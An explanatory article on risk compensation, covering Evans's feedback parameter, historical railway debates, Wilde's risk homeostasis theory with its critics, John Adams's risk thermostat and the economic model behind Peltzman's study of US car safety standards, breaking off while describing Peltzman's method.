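# Risk compensation: do safety measures lead people to take more risks?

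## What risk compensation means and where the idea came from

Risk compensation means taking more risks in response to a safety measure that makes people safer or makes them feel safer. For example, metal studs help winter tyres grip icy roads, so a driver who fits them can take a bend at the old speed with less chance of skidding, or can take it faster. Rumar and colleagues measured speeds on a Swedish bend without the drivers noticing, and reported in 1976 that cars with studs went faster. In Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter, the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans adds that the extra speed used up only part of the extra grip, so the cars with studs still had a wider margin before skidding than the cars without.

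The idea also applies outside road safety. In a lecture on injury prevention published in 2000, James Hedlund gave childproof caps on medicine bottles and hard hats on building sites as examples of measures that might change behaviour in unplanned ways, with people "using up" the added safety through riskier actions. This matters when deciding whether to require a safety device, because engineering tests normally assume that people will go on behaving as they did. Vrolix (2006) uses airbags as an example in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. Suppose engineers show that an airbag cuts the risk of injury in a given crash by 25 percent. Injuries on the roads will fall by 25 percent only if drivers go on crashing as often and as hard as before. If drivers speed up, or drive more often after drinking, injuries will fall by less.

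### Three questions that need separate answers

People who argue about risk compensation tend to confuse three questions: whether people change their behaviour in response to a safety measure, whether that change cancels the measure's benefit, and whether it shifts the harm to other people.

Roadside speed measurements can show that drivers change their behaviour, but not that the safety benefit has gone, since driving faster on much better tyres may still be safer. Vrolix points out that, even under the theory, people who respond to a safety device by taking more risks than they otherwise would may well end up safer than they were before they had it. Researchers need to count crashes, injuries or deaths to find out how much of the benefit remains.

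A study of a safety measure can mislead if it counts only the people the measure protects. If drivers with seat belts and airbags drive faster, deaths inside cars could fall while pedestrian deaths rise, and a study of car occupants alone would show only the fall. The economist Sam Peltzman reported a shift of this kind in his 1975 study of American car standards. Research on product safety more generally has not settled whether users' reactions harm other people. Traynor's *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* describes many analyses in which they do, and other analyses in which the reactions reduce the benefit but leave bystanders no worse off.

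### The terms

Behavioural adaptation, the widest term, covers any change in behaviour after a safety measure, whether towards more caution or less, although Vrolix notes that researchers mostly use it for unwelcome changes. If fastening a seat belt reminded drivers that they might crash, and they drove more carefully, that would be behavioural adaptation but the opposite of risk compensation. Economists usually call risk compensation "offsetting behaviour" or the "Peltzman effect".

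The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed risk homeostasis, a much stronger claim than risk compensation. He argued that people return to the level of risk they are willing to accept, so accident losses go back to their former level unless that accepted level changes. Someone can think risk compensation happens, even to a large degree, without accepting risk homeostasis.

Risk compensation closely resembles moral hazard, an idea from insurance, because in both cases people have less to lose by being careless. A driver whose insurer will pay for damage has less reason to avoid causing it, and may take less care. But insurance changes who bears the financial loss, whereas a helmet or an airbag changes how badly someone is hurt.

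Crash-avoidance measures, such as better brakes, make crashes less likely, while injury-reduction measures, such as seat belts and helmets, make them less harmful. Drivers can feel better brakes every time they slow down, but a seat belt protects them only in a crash, which most drivers hardly ever experience. This is some reason to expect drivers to react more to better brakes than to belts, and Evans thinks the evidence supports this.

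In *Driver behavior*, Evans (2004) distinguishes between what drivers can do and what they actually do. Ordinary driving is self-paced, meaning that drivers choose how hard to make the task. They can use extra skill or better equipment to drive faster, overtake more tightly or make a phone call, instead of to drive more safely. Drivers mostly lose that choice when someone else sets the pace. Helsinki's bus and streetcar drivers, for example, had timetables to keep, and their crash rates correlated strongly with their scores on performance tests. Holders of American national racing licences, who could choose their own pace on public roads, had more crashes per year than other drivers of the same sex and similar age.

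Evans points out that bold people may be more likely to take up racing, so skill may not be what made the racers bold. In a selection effect like this, a difference arises because cautious or reckless people choose the training or equipment, not because it changes them. The same doubt applies to the studded tyres, since drivers in a hurry might be keener to buy them.

### Evans's feedback parameter

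Evans's 1991 chapter offers a simple way to put a size on the reaction. Call the safety gain that a measure would bring if nobody changed their behaviour the engineering estimate. Then

**actual gain = (1 + f) × engineering estimate**

where f, the feedback parameter, stands for the net effect of people's reactions. Take a device that engineers expect to cut deaths by 40 percent. Deaths in fact fall by 30 percent. Dividing 30 by 40 gives 0.75, so 1 + f = 0.75 and f = −0.25. Behaviour has cancelled a quarter of the expected gain, and three quarters remain.

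The table applies the formula to the same imaginary device, alongside real measures that Evans places in each range.

| Value of f | Effect of the reaction | Device expected to cut deaths by 40% | A case in Evans's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Adds to the gain | f = 0.25: deaths fall by 50% | The 1974 US speed limit of 55 mph, if it also made other roads safer |
| 0 | No net effect | Deaths fall by 40% | Protective beams inside car doors, which most drivers do not know about |
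| Between −1 and 0 | Partial offset | f = −0.25: deaths fall by 30% | Studded tyres |
| −1 | Complete offset | Deaths stay the same | New traffic signals, which changed the types of crash but not the total |
| Below −1 | Perverse offset | f = −1.5: deaths rise by 20% | Painted pedestrian crossings |

An experiment by Evans and Herman, published in 1976, comes closest to giving a value for f. Drivers sat in a stationary car where two private roads crossed and chose the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an approaching car. The experimenters set the stationary car to accelerate either briskly or sluggishly. The brisk setting should have given drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter and so kept only 0.13 seconds of it. If safety is measured by this margin, f is about −0.74. Evans does not calculate this figure, and it would be rash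 to apply it to real crashes. For most safety measures, Evans considers the evidence too uncertain to give more than a range for f.

Herms (1972) compared 400 painted crossings with 400 unpainted ones over five years. Drivers hit 177 pedestrians on the painted crossings, killing 18, and 31 on the unpainted ones, killing 3. More people used the painted crossings, which explains part of the gap, but casualties per user were still about twice as high there. Evans reads this as clear evidence that the paint backfired by making pedestrians feel secure without making drivers more careful. Evans may well be right, but somebody chose which crossings to paint, so comparing them with unpainted ones is weaker evidence than comparing the same crossings before and after painting.

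The formula also applies to changes expected to reduce safety, such as a move to smaller cars. In a collision between two small cars, each driver's risk of death or serious injury is 2.35 times the risk when two large cars collide. Yet Evans found that collisions between small cars produced 30 percent fewer injuries and deaths relative to the number of cars registered, after correcting for drivers' ages, because small cars collided with each other so much less often. Drivers of small cars may be taking more care. Another possibility, which Evans credits to Rothengatter, is that people who like speed buy large cars.

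The formula describes what happened but does not explain why. Evans intended this. He disliked the term "risk compensation" because it assumes both a direction and a mechanism before anyone has measured anything, and he preferred "human behavior feedback". In practice, researchers cannot estimate f for a new measure until people have started using it, and even then the estimate depends on whose injuries they count. For example, a measure could have an f near 0 for drivers and still cause serious harm to pedestrians.

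### The idea before 1975

Peltzman's study made the subject famous, but the argument is at least a century older and began on the railways. In *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879), Charles Francis Adams recorded it as an objection he was already tired of hearing. Adams had been a railroad commissioner in Massachusetts for ten years and had investigated two serious disasters. He wanted American companies to adopt block signals, which keep a train out of a section of line until the train ahead has left it. Opponents replied that such systems "breed dependence and carelessness". They said engine-drivers would come to trust the signals completely, become reckless and then blame the signals for the accidents. Some added that electric signals would fail in storms, when men trained to rely on them needed them most.

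Adams gave the argument no weight, and took his main answer from Captain Tyler's reports to Britain's Board of Trade in 1872 and 1873. Tyler allowed that men might trust the equipment too much, but replied that experience showed the risk to be far greater without it, and that the worst negligence came from men who had grown used to danger because they lacked it. He argued that railway staff who had to take risks every day to do their work stopped noticing the risks, and that managers could hardly enforce rules that the work forced staff to break. Proper equipment made stricter discipline possible. In Evans's terms, Tyler accepted that trust in the equipment could push f in the negative direction, denied that this brought it anywhere near −1, and described a second effect that pushed f in the positive direction.

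Adams also gave an example of how the objection could cause harm. British companies had long left locomotive crews exposed to wind and rain because they believed a comfortable driver would grow careless and fall asleep. The men drank to keep warm, so the companies had to check that they were sober before they boarded.

All this is weak evidence by later standards. Adams was campaigning for the signals, and neither he nor Tyler, in the passage he quotes, compared accident rates on similar lines with and without them. Adams also accepted more of the idea than he seems to. He listed a recklessness "almost inseparable from a long immunity from disaster" among the great sources of danger on a railway. And when he denied that accidents were especially common in storms, he suggested that people might keep a sharper lookout in bad weather, which would be risk compensation in the other direction,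 with people taking more care when the danger is greater.

Gibson and Crooks (1938) brought the idea to driving in a footnote to *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*. The paper describes two regions ahead of the car: the field the driver sees as safe to travel through, and the smaller zone the car needs to stop. Driving begins to feel dangerous when the stopping zone grows nearly as large as the field. In their account, drivers keep the ratio between the two constant. Better brakes shrink the stopping zone, but the driver soon learns its new size and then "allows only the same relative margin between field and zone as before". More efficient brakes would therefore not by themselves make driving safer.

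Ignoring reaction time, stopping distance grows with the square of speed and shrinks in proportion to braking force. A driver whose brakes become 20 percent stronger can therefore go about 10 percent faster and still stop in the same distance, but a crash that happens before the driver can brake will involve about 20 percent more energy. So a constant ratio would cancel all of the expected gain in avoiding crashes, and could make some of the remaining crashes worse. The footnote was a deduction from a theory, and measurements were needed to show whether drivers hold the ratio constant.

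A decade later the statistician R. J. Smeed did not go that far. Smeed (1949), in *Some statistical aspects of road safety research*, a paper read to the Royal Statistical Society in November 1948, compared accident rates between countries and examined how well various preventive methods had worked. In a passage reproduced in Evans's 1991 chapter, Smeed discussed the opinion that better roads and longer sight lines merely let motorists drive faster, leaving the number of accidents unchanged. He thought there would "nearly always be a tendency of this sort", but saw no reason why it should exactly cancel the benefit every time. Some measures would probably cause more accidents and others fewer, and he thought it sensible to choose those that caused fewer. Smeed thus separated whether behaviour changes from how much benefit remains, and much of the later dispute comes from people confusing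 these two questions.

Economists took up the subject in 1970, when Lave and Weber suggested in a benefit-cost analysis of car safety features that drivers might respond to such features by going faster.

Four main positions have come out of this history. Wilde holds that people return to the level of risk they accept, so a device lowers accident losses for long only if it changes how much risk they want. Economists in Peltzman's line hold that drivers trade some of their added safety for speed and other things they value, and that only data can show how much. Evans and others hold that drivers react more to a measure when they can feel it change how the car handles than when it protects them only in a crash. Some people still take Captain Tyler's view that protection may well make people a little careless, but that going without it does far more harm.

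## Risk homeostasis: the claim that people restore the risk they accept

Wilde (1982) went much further than Smeed or Evans. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, he tried to fit the evidence on human behaviour and road accidents into a single theory, and concluded that a population's accident rate is "ultimately dependent on one factor only, the target level of risk". By this he meant the amount of risk people accept because they expect it to bring them the greatest overall benefit. He extended the idea, more speculatively, to illnesses that depend on how people live.

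The word "homeostasis" comes from physiology. A healthy body sweats or shivers to stay near 37°C, but during a fever it maintains a higher temperature. Wilde claimed that people regulate accident rates in a similar way, not that the rates stay constant. In his theory, the rates change permanently only when the amount of risk people want changes.

### The closed loop

A driver is going home on a winter evening. The risk she is willing to take to get there at a reasonable hour is her target. She also keeps judging how dangerous the drive is. In *Target Risk 3* (2014), the last edition of his book on the theory, Wilde traces this judgment to her past experience of traffic, her assessment of the road ahead, and her confidence that she can cope with it.

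In Wilde's theory, a driver compares the danger she perceives with the danger she accepts. If the danger seems greater than the trip justifies, she slows down, leaves a longer gap or turns back. If it seems lower than she accepts, she speeds up or lets her attention wander. Wilde does not assume that she does this consciously.

Each adjustment a driver makes carries a real chance of a crash, whatever she believes about it. The sum of those chances over all drivers for a year is the accident rate. That rate affects how much danger drivers expect, because some of them crash, many more skid or have a near miss, and others hear about a neighbour's accident. Their changed sense of the danger then affects the adjustments they make the next year.

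The last step takes time, so Wilde's theory allows that a new measure may work for a while. When a change makes people overestimate the danger, they take too much care until experience corrects them. Wilde's standard example is that countries that switched the side of the road they drove on, as Sweden did in 1967, had fewer accidents at first, but the improvement did not last. The example appears in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a debate for and against the theory by Wilde, Robertson and Pless.

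Wilde puts the target level of risk outside the loop, like the setting on a household thermostat. The thermostat switches the furnace on or off depending on how the room's temperature compares with the setting, and the furnace changes the room's temperature, but nothing in this cycle changes the setting. Insulating the house saves fuel, but the room settles at the same temperature. For Wilde, better brakes and straighter roads are like insulation. So is driver training, because it improves how well people perceive danger or handle a car without changing how much risk they accept.

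### What sets the target

Wilde lists four kinds of cost and benefit that move the dial.

| What people expect | Example | Effect on accepted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of riskier behaviour | Speeding saves time | Raises it |
| Costs of riskier behaviour | Fines and repair bills | Lowers it |
| Benefits of safer behaviour | An insurance discount for a year without accidents | Lowers it |
| Costs of safer behaviour | Friends mock a cautious driver | Raises it |

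The target level of risk is therefore an optimum. A person could cut the risk of a road accident almost to zero by staying indoors, but would lose their job and most of their friendships. The theory also does not assume that people enjoy danger. A delivery driver who hates danger may still accept a lot of it because the job pays by the parcel.

A little algebra shows how strong Wilde's case can be. Suppose someone drives D kilometres at speed v. The trip takes D/v hours, and the driver values each hour at w. The chance of a crash is a × vᵏ, where a reflects how dangerous the car and road are and k how steeply danger rises with speed. A crash costs the driver L. The whole trip then costs

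**wD/v + L × a × vᵏ**

The first term is the driver's time and the second is the expected loss from a crash. Going faster shrinks the first and swells the second, so the cheapest speed lies somewhere between crawling and racing. Setting the derivative to zero gives k × L × a × vᵏ = wD/v. In words, the expected accident loss is 1/k of the value of the time the trip takes, and so

**expected accident loss per hour of driving = w/k**

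Neither a nor L appears in the result. Suppose k is 4 and engineers halve a with better tyres. The driver goes about 15 percent faster, and the loss per hour returns exactly to its previous level. If they instead halve L with a better airbag, the driver crashes twice as often per hour, and the loss per hour is again unchanged. But if the driver's time becomes more valuable, w rises and so does the accident loss. And if an employer pays a bonus that the driver forfeits in a crash, part of the expected loss is the lost bonus, so less of it is injury. The model reproduces nearly all of Wilde's theory with a driver who only wants to minimise the combined loss from travel time and crashes.

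The result depends heavily on its assumptions, though. The driver has to know how dangerous the road is, bear all the consequences of a crash and be free to choose any speed, and all the danger has to depend on that speed. If some of the danger comes from other people's mistakes, a safer car removes part of it and the driver has no reason to put all of it back. When any of these conditions fails, drivers generally no longer offset the safety measure exactly. The algebra shows that sensible people could offset a safety measure completely, but not that they usually do.

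### Which accident rate should stay the same?

According to Shannon's *Road-accident data*, Wilde predicted that conventional safety measures, which do not change people's motives, will not reduce accidents per unit of time spent in an activity. Wilde also applied the theory to losses per head of population. Deaths per kilometre have fallen enormously in rich countries since the early days of motoring, but this does not by itself refute him because his prediction concerns those other rates.

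The driver with the better tyres has the same expected loss per hour as before, but she covers 15 percent more ground in that hour, so her loss per kilometre is 13 percent lower. The engineers expected it to be 50 percent lower. On Evans's scale, f is −1 if researchers count by the hour and about −0.74 if they count by the kilometre. Deaths per kilometre could therefore fall for decades as a country builds faster roads, without contradicting Wilde's theory.

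Road deaths per head equal deaths per hour of travel multiplied by the hours each person travels, so both rates can hold steady only while people spend about the same time on the road. Wilde accounts for this by treating the amount of driving as part of the risk that people choose. In *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, he compared economic upswings and downturns in seven countries with their yearly road deaths per head, and found that the economy influenced the deaths. He argued that economic conditions change how much risk people will accept, both in how far they drive and in how they drive.

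That fits the algebra, in which people accept more danger when their time is worth more money. But deaths could also rise in a boom even if every driver took exactly as much care as before, because more goods move by lorry and more young people can afford cars and nights out. Wilde would count much of this as a rise in accepted risk, since people chose to travel. He can do so consistently, but the more broadly he defines the target level of risk, the harder it becomes to find a change in deaths that he could not attribute to it. This problem contributed to a long dispute over whether anyone could test the theory.

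### The first replies

Wilde's paper drew immediate criticism in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Slovic and Fischhoff (*Targeting risks*) and Graham (1982, *On Wilde's Theory of Risk Homeostasis*) replied in the same volume. Wilde answered his critics there in *Critical Issues in Risk Homeostasis Theory*.

Earlier work by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff shows a weakness in the loop. Their 1978 paper with Sarah Lichtenstein, *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, put the chance of death at about one in 3.5 million for each person's car trip in the United States, and the chance of a disabling injury at about one in 100,000. Nobody can feel the difference between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000. A driver whose new car halved the danger could drive for years without a crash to learn from, and would have had much the same experience in the old car.

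In his 1998 overview of the theory, Wilde responded that people do not rely on accident statistics, because they also have direct and much more frequent experience of danger. A driver who brakes hard twice a week gets plenty of information. Such experience allows the feedback loop to work for measures that change how often people have a fright, such as better tyres. It helps much less with an airbag, which changes only what happens in the rare crash. Drivers might still react because they know the airbag is there, but they would have to guess how much extra risk it allowed them, and nothing in their ordinary driving would correct a wrong guess. A general feeling of being protected is therefore not enough for complete compensation, which requires people to get the amount right, at least on average.

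John Graham, the other critic, was a policy analyst who soon afterwards re-examined Peltzman's figures with Steven Garber. Economists of that kind tend to have a different objection to Wilde, which is that the target level of risk isn't independent of safety measures. People who insulate a house often turn the heating up because warmth now costs them less. Similarly, a device that lets people give up less to be safe may lead them to choose more safety, and they would then offset only part of the gain. Wilde defines the target as the risk that brings the greatest benefit, but a safety device changes what a person gains by taking a given risk. His definition therefore gives no general reason to expect the target to stay the same. The target stays the same in the algebra above only because the assumptions happen to balance.

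This may be the most damaging objection to the theory, because even if all of Wilde's assumptions about motives are correct, complete offset is still only a special case.

### The delta illusion

Wilde thought that much of the evidence for safety measures rested on a mistake he called the delta illusion. If a river reaches the sea through three equal channels, an engineer who dams two of them and measures only the dry beds might conclude that the flow into the sea has fallen by two thirds, when all the water now runs through the third channel. Reducing the flow would require a change upstream.

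Wilde's warning that preventing accidents in one place may move them elsewhere is sound. A road authority that straightens a dangerous bend and counts accidents only there may miss new ones a kilometre further on, where drivers now arrive faster. Wilde and his opponents debated this possibility. But comparing accidents to water flowing through channels assumes what Wilde needs to prove. Water blocked from one channel must flow somewhere else, whereas a prevented accident need not happen anywhere. Only a count that includes all the places where accidents could have moved can show whether they did.

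Wilde argued that flood defences had failed to reduce deaths from floods because people settle on the land behind levees and dams, which looks safe. Floods become rarer, but a flood that does break through endangers more people. The geographer Gilbert White had described the same pattern of settlement in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), and it is a good example of people responding to protection by increasing their exposure to the hazard.

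Settlement on flood plains is a poor case for complete offset. If yearly flood deaths hold steady while a country's population doubles, each resident's chance of drowning in a flood halves, and Wilde himself measures losses per head. The settlers also gained something by taking the risk, usually flat, fertile land near water. And they may simply have misjudged the danger. Someone who believes that a levee has ended flooding for good has taken on a risk unknowingly, rather than restored a level of risk they accept. That mistake calls for better information about floods and is little evidence that people have a target level of risk.

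Wilde's other example was a set of trials in which doctors advised one group of smokers to quit and gave another group no such advice. The advised group smoked less but did not live noticeably longer. Wilde took this as a sign that more deaths from other causes had offset the reduction in deaths from smoking.

In *A randomised controlled trial of anti-smoking advice* (1982), Geoffrey Rose and colleagues reported a trial of this sort among 1,445 British men at high risk of heart and lung disease. Over ten years, the men who received advice had 18 percent fewer deaths from coronary heart disease and 23 percent fewer from lung cancer than the others. Total deaths hardly differed, partly because more of the advised men died of other cancers. This does not establish that the men restored their earlier level of risk, because nobody showed that they had taken up new dangers to replace smoking, and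 the trial was small enough for chance to account for the differences. After twenty years, total mortality was 7 percent lower in the advised group, a difference that could still be due to chance.

A larger trial produced evidence against Wilde's claim. Nicholas Anthonisen and colleagues (2005), in *The Effects of a Smoking Cessation Intervention on 14.5-Year Mortality*, followed 5,887 North American smokers with early lung disease. Those assigned to an intensive programme for quitting died at a rate of 8.8 per 1,000 a year, against 10.4 for those who received their usual care. Only about a fifth of the programme group had quit for good after five years, so the benefit to those who quit was probably much larger. The smoking trials no longer support risk homeostasis. The early ones never gave it much support, because everyone eventually dies of something, and preventing one cause of death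 always raises the share of deaths from other causes, even if people change nothing else about how they live.

Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, point out that accident figures bear on only half of the question: what happens to losses after the danger changes. Even perfect figures could not show whether people have a target level of risk, or whether new costs and benefits would shift it.

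### Paying people to avoid accidents

Wilde's theory implies that lowering the target level of risk would save lives, and he spent much of his career on how to do it, so it is unfair to call him a fatalist about safety, as critics sometimes do. He looked for ways to change the four costs and benefits. Fines raise the cost of risky behaviour, but police catch few offenders, and a fine for speeding does not discourage tailgating. He preferred to reward people for going a period without an accident, so that they could not earn the reward by being careful in one way and careless in another. He called the broader approach "expectationism", the idea that people take more care to stay alive when they have more to look forward to.

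His best evidence came from two American mines. Denise Fox, B. L. Hopkins and W. Kent Anger (1987), in *The long-term effects of a token economy on safety performance in open-pit mining*, described a scheme that began at a uranium mine in 1972 and at a coal mine in 1975. Workers earned trading stamps, exchangeable for household goods, if they avoided injuries that kept them off work, and earned more if everyone in their work group did the same. They also earned stamps for safety suggestions that the company adopted, and lost stamps if they or their group had an injury, damaged equipment or failed to report an accident.

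Days lost to injury fell by roughly 90% or more at both mines. The gains lasted for years, and the companies saved far more than they spent on stamps. The second mine started giving out stamps later than the first and improved only after it did, so a general trend in mining is not a very convincing explanation.

Both mines were also dangerous to begin with, and an unusually bad record tends to improve somewhat with or without a scheme, although this would hardly explain such a large and lasting fall. A bigger worry is that miners may have hidden injuries. A miner with a sprained wrist knew that his workmates could lose their stamps if he reported it, and he could come in and do light work instead. There was a penalty for hiding accidents, but it applied only if someone found out. The US Government Accountability Office (2012), in *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs*,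 found little research on the problem in general, but several experts told it that rewards for low injury counts can discourage workers from reporting injuries. Equipment damage and accident costs also fell, which suggests that the mines did become safer, since damaged equipment is harder to hide than a minor injury.

Even if the whole improvement was real, it would not favour Wilde's theory over others, because almost any account of human behaviour predicts that people will take more care to avoid accidents when they are paid to. Wilde's distinctive claim is that physical safety measures fail unless accepted risk changes, and the mines did not test it. The results may even count slightly against it, because workers also earned stamps for practical improvements to the mine, and these may have prevented some accidents. Nobody separated their effect from that of rewarding workers for their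 own safety records.

### John Adams's risk thermostat

John Adams, a geographer at University College London, modified Wilde's thermostat model. In *Risk* (1995), he assumes that everyone has some propensity to take risks, which varies from person to person. The rewards of taking risks encourage people to take them, and accidents, their own or other people's, shape how dangerous the world seems. When people act, they balance their propensity to take risks against the danger they perceive. The more risks they take, the larger both their rewards and their losses will be on average.

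So far Adams's model is close to Wilde's, with rewards included alongside accidents. Adams then adds culture, using four broad types of outlook taken from the anthropologists Mary Douglas and Michael Thompson. Individualists trust their own judgement and see nature as forgiving. Egalitarians think nature is fragile and want precautions. Hierarchists expect experts and rules to keep danger within limits, while fatalists see little point in trying to control it. Adams treats these outlooks as filters on what people notice. An individualist and an egalitarian can look at the same accident figures for a road and reach opposite views of how dangerous it is, and more data may not resolve their disagreement.

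This helps explain why arguments about safety go on for so long, but it makes prediction harder. Wilde's theory implies that a new safety device will leave losses per hour unchanged. If filters alter how people see both rewards and dangers, almost any reaction is possible, and a researcher would need to know a lot about a group's outlook to predict its behavior. Adams accepted this, because he offered the thermostat as a way of thinking about risk and did not expect anyone to put numbers into it.

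His other addition matters more for policy. Wilde's loop describes one population regulating its own losses, but on the road many people's thermostats interact, and some people can do far more damage than others. If a lorry driver and a cyclist collide, the cyclist is much more likely to die. The driver's danger barely changes with how close he passes, so keeping his own risk steady gives him little reason to leave more room. The cyclist has strong reason to take care, and may end up taking care for both of them or stop cycling. Protecting the driver further could therefore make the road worse for the cyclist even if the driver's own losses never changed. Adams made this argument against seat belt laws in particular.

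The same reasoning led Adams to distrust accident counts as a measure of danger. *One False Move* (1990), which he wrote with Mayer Hillman and John Whitelegg, reported that 80 percent of English seven- and eight-year-olds went to school without an adult in 1971, and only 9 percent in 1990. Child deaths on the roads fell over the same period. Adams and his colleagues thought this was because parents found the roads so dangerous that they no longer let their children near them, although a government could read the fall as proof that the roads had become safer. The children had also lost much of their freedom, which casualty figures did not measure.

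Adams differs most from Wilde on this point, because Wilde's theory relies on accident losses to measure how much risk people accept. Adams argues that a low accident count may mean either that a place is safe or that people are frightened of it, and that researchers cannot tell which from the count alone. This seems right, and it makes both theories hard to test with national statistics. The statistics can still help if researchers also measure who uses a road and how, as the school survey did.

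By 2007 Adams believed his side was winning the argument. In *Risk compensation deniers*, he answered a sceptic who had called the idea "a stretch" by pointing to the popularity of shared space, a street design style associated with the Dutch engineer Hans Monderman. Designers remove kerbs, signs and signals so that drivers feel less sure of their right of way and take more care. Adams also quoted research for the British government's street design manual, which listed risk homeostasis among the most important considerations and defined it as drivers adjusting their behaviour "to maintain a consistent level of risk". That is Wilde's strong claim, but shared space can work even if that claim is false, as long as drivers who feel less safe slow down somewhat, which Smeed would have accepted in 1948.

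## The economic account and Peltzman's study of US car standards

Economists assume, much as Wilde does, that a driver weighs time against danger, but they don't assume she has a target level of risk to return to. In their account, she accepts some danger, among other drawbacks, in order to drive faster. A safety device reduces the danger of driving at a given speed, and how much faster she then drives depends on how much she wants the extra speed.

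### Speed as something drivers buy

The letters start afresh here. A driver chooses a speed s for a trip. B(s) is what that speed is worth to her, p(s) is her chance of crashing, and L is what a crash would cost her. She picks the speed that makes

**B(s) − p(s)L**

as large as possible. Each extra kilometre per hour brings her some benefit. It also raises her chance of crashing slightly, and that increase multiplied by L is what the extra speed costs her. She speeds up until the extra benefit no longer covers the extra cost. If a padded dashboard halves L, it halves the cost of each extra kilometre per hour too. Her old speed is now too slow for her, although she likes danger no more than she did before.

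Suppose p = ks², where k reflects how dangerous the road is, so that driving twice as fast makes a crash four times as likely. The engineering estimate is then that halving L halves her expected loss. The actual change depends on the shape of B.

Suppose a driver has a fixed distance to cover and values speed only for the time it saves. Travel time is proportional to 1/s, so B = −v/s, where v measures how much she minds the delay. The extra benefit of speed is v/s² and the extra expected loss is 2ksL. Setting them equal gives s³ = v/(2kL), so halving L multiplies her speed by the cube root of 2, or 1.26. Her chance of a crash rises by 59 percent. Because the loss from each crash is halved, her expected loss still falls, but by 21 percent instead of 50, which makes f about −0.59. Her expected loss per hour stays the same, as in the earlier algebra on Wilde's theory.

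Other drivers value speed differently. If a driver gets the same benefit from every 10 percent increase in speed, however fast he is already going, then B = v ln s. A courier who works a fixed shift and is paid by the kilometre gets the same benefit from every extra kilometre per hour, so B = vs. The table shows the result of halving L in each case.

| Benefit of speed | Speed | Crashes | Driver's expected loss | f for the driver |
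|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = −v/s | Up 26% | Up 59% | Down 21% | −0.59 |
| B = v ln s | Up 41% | Double | Unchanged | −1 |
| B = vs | Doubles | Four times as many | Doubles | −3 |

No courier could double his speed in traffic, but the direction of the result does not depend on his doing so. A driver who calculates correctly and cares about his own safety can end up in more danger because his car is safer. *Beneficial safety decreases* (Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz, 2010) reports that the economist Kip Viscusi, who had studied safety caps on medicine bottles, thought the conditions for a perverse offset were hard to meet, but that such an offset was conceivable if people misjudge the chance of an accident.

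The economist David Henderson, writing on Econlib in 2023, compares risk compensation to the law of demand. When petrol gets cheaper, people buy more of it, but the law doesn't imply that they will spend as much on petrol as before. He calls the analogy imperfect, but in this model it is exact. L is the price of a crash, p is the quantity of crashes the driver "buys", and the expected loss is the total spending. When L falls, the expected loss falls if demand responds weakly to the price, rises if it responds strongly, and stays the same (complete offset) only if it responds in exact proportion.

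The same algebra applies to an old joke, usually credited to Gordon Tullock, that the best safety device would be a sharp spike in the middle of the steering wheel. If the spike made a driver's loss from a crash eight times as large, the first driver in the table would halve her speed and have a quarter as many crashes. The people around her would be much safer, but her own expected loss would double.

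Two changes make the example more realistic. The first is to include losses other than injury in L, such as repair bills, lost time and perhaps a court case, none of which a seat belt reduces. If injury makes up 60 percent of L and a belt halves that part, L falls by 30 percent, and the first driver speeds up enough to have 27 percent more crashes. Her expected injuries fall by 37 percent, so f is about −0.27 instead of −0.59. The second change is to account for how drivers affect one another. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) set out a model in which each driver's chance of a crash depends on everybody's speed and position, and all drivers consider what the others will do when making their own choices. A driver surrounded by people who have sped up may slow down to protect herself or speed up to keep pace. Adding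 up the reactions of drivers taken one at a time can therefore give the wrong total.

### Who pays for the extra crashes

A driver's seat belt does not protect pedestrians. In the first row of the table, the driver keeps two fifths of the expected gain, but anyone she might hit faces 59 percent more crashes that are just as dangerous as before. If 75 of every 100 road deaths were of people in cars and 25 were of people outside them, the change would result in about 60 deaths in cars and 40 outside. The total would hardly change, even though drivers offset only part of their own protection. A study of total deaths would therefore give an f of almost −1, against −0.59 for car occupants alone.

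If the driver had kept to her old speed, the safer car would have cut her combined cost of time and expected crashes by 17 percent. By speeding up, she cuts it by 21 percent. Henderson, who attended the workshop at the University of California, Los Angeles, where Peltzman first presented his results, pressed him on the benefit of arriving sooner, which a full comparison of costs and benefits would count. Peltzman was asking only whether the law had achieved its aim of reducing deaths. That seems the right question for a law meant to save lives, especially since the people who are run over do not get the benefit of arriving sooner.

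### What Peltzman tested

Peltzman's model is close to this one. As Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz summarise it, a driver covering a given distance chooses how long to take and how much to spend on precautions, to earn as much as possible on average. A quicker trip leaves more time to earn but carries more risk of an accident. A safer car reduces the loss from an accident but also encourages the driver to hurry, so the number of deaths can rise or fall. Peltzman called the hurrying "driving intensity", which covers tailgating and risky overtaking as well as speed.

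He applied the model to American rules that followed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) lists the main ones: seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, a windscreen that resists penetration, a padded instrument panel and a dual braking system. All but the brakes are injury-reduction measures.

According to a Cato Institute article, supporters predicted that the seat belt standards would cut the death rate of car occupants by 10 to 25 percent by 1972. Peltzman took the technical studies to imply that yearly road deaths would be 20 percent higher without the required devices, so the devices would have prevented one in six of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. About 55,000 Americans died on the roads in 1972, so by this estimate the devices would have saved some 11,000 lives that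 year.

Comparing deaths before and after 1966 could not show whether the law had saved those lives. According to Maheshri and Winston, the American road death rate fell by an average of 3 percent a year between 1920 and 2010. At that pace, it would fall by 19 percent in seven years, slightly more than was expected from the devices. So Peltzman had to estimate what would have happened without the law.

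Peltzman first fitted an equation relating the yearly death rate from 1947 to 1965 to the cost of an accident, people's incomes, alcohol consumption, average driving speed, the share of young people in the population and a steady trend over time. He then put the actual figures for these factors from 1966 to 1972 into the equation to estimate what the death rate would have been if the old relationships had continued. If the standards worked as the engineers predicted, the actual death rate should have fallen well below this projection.

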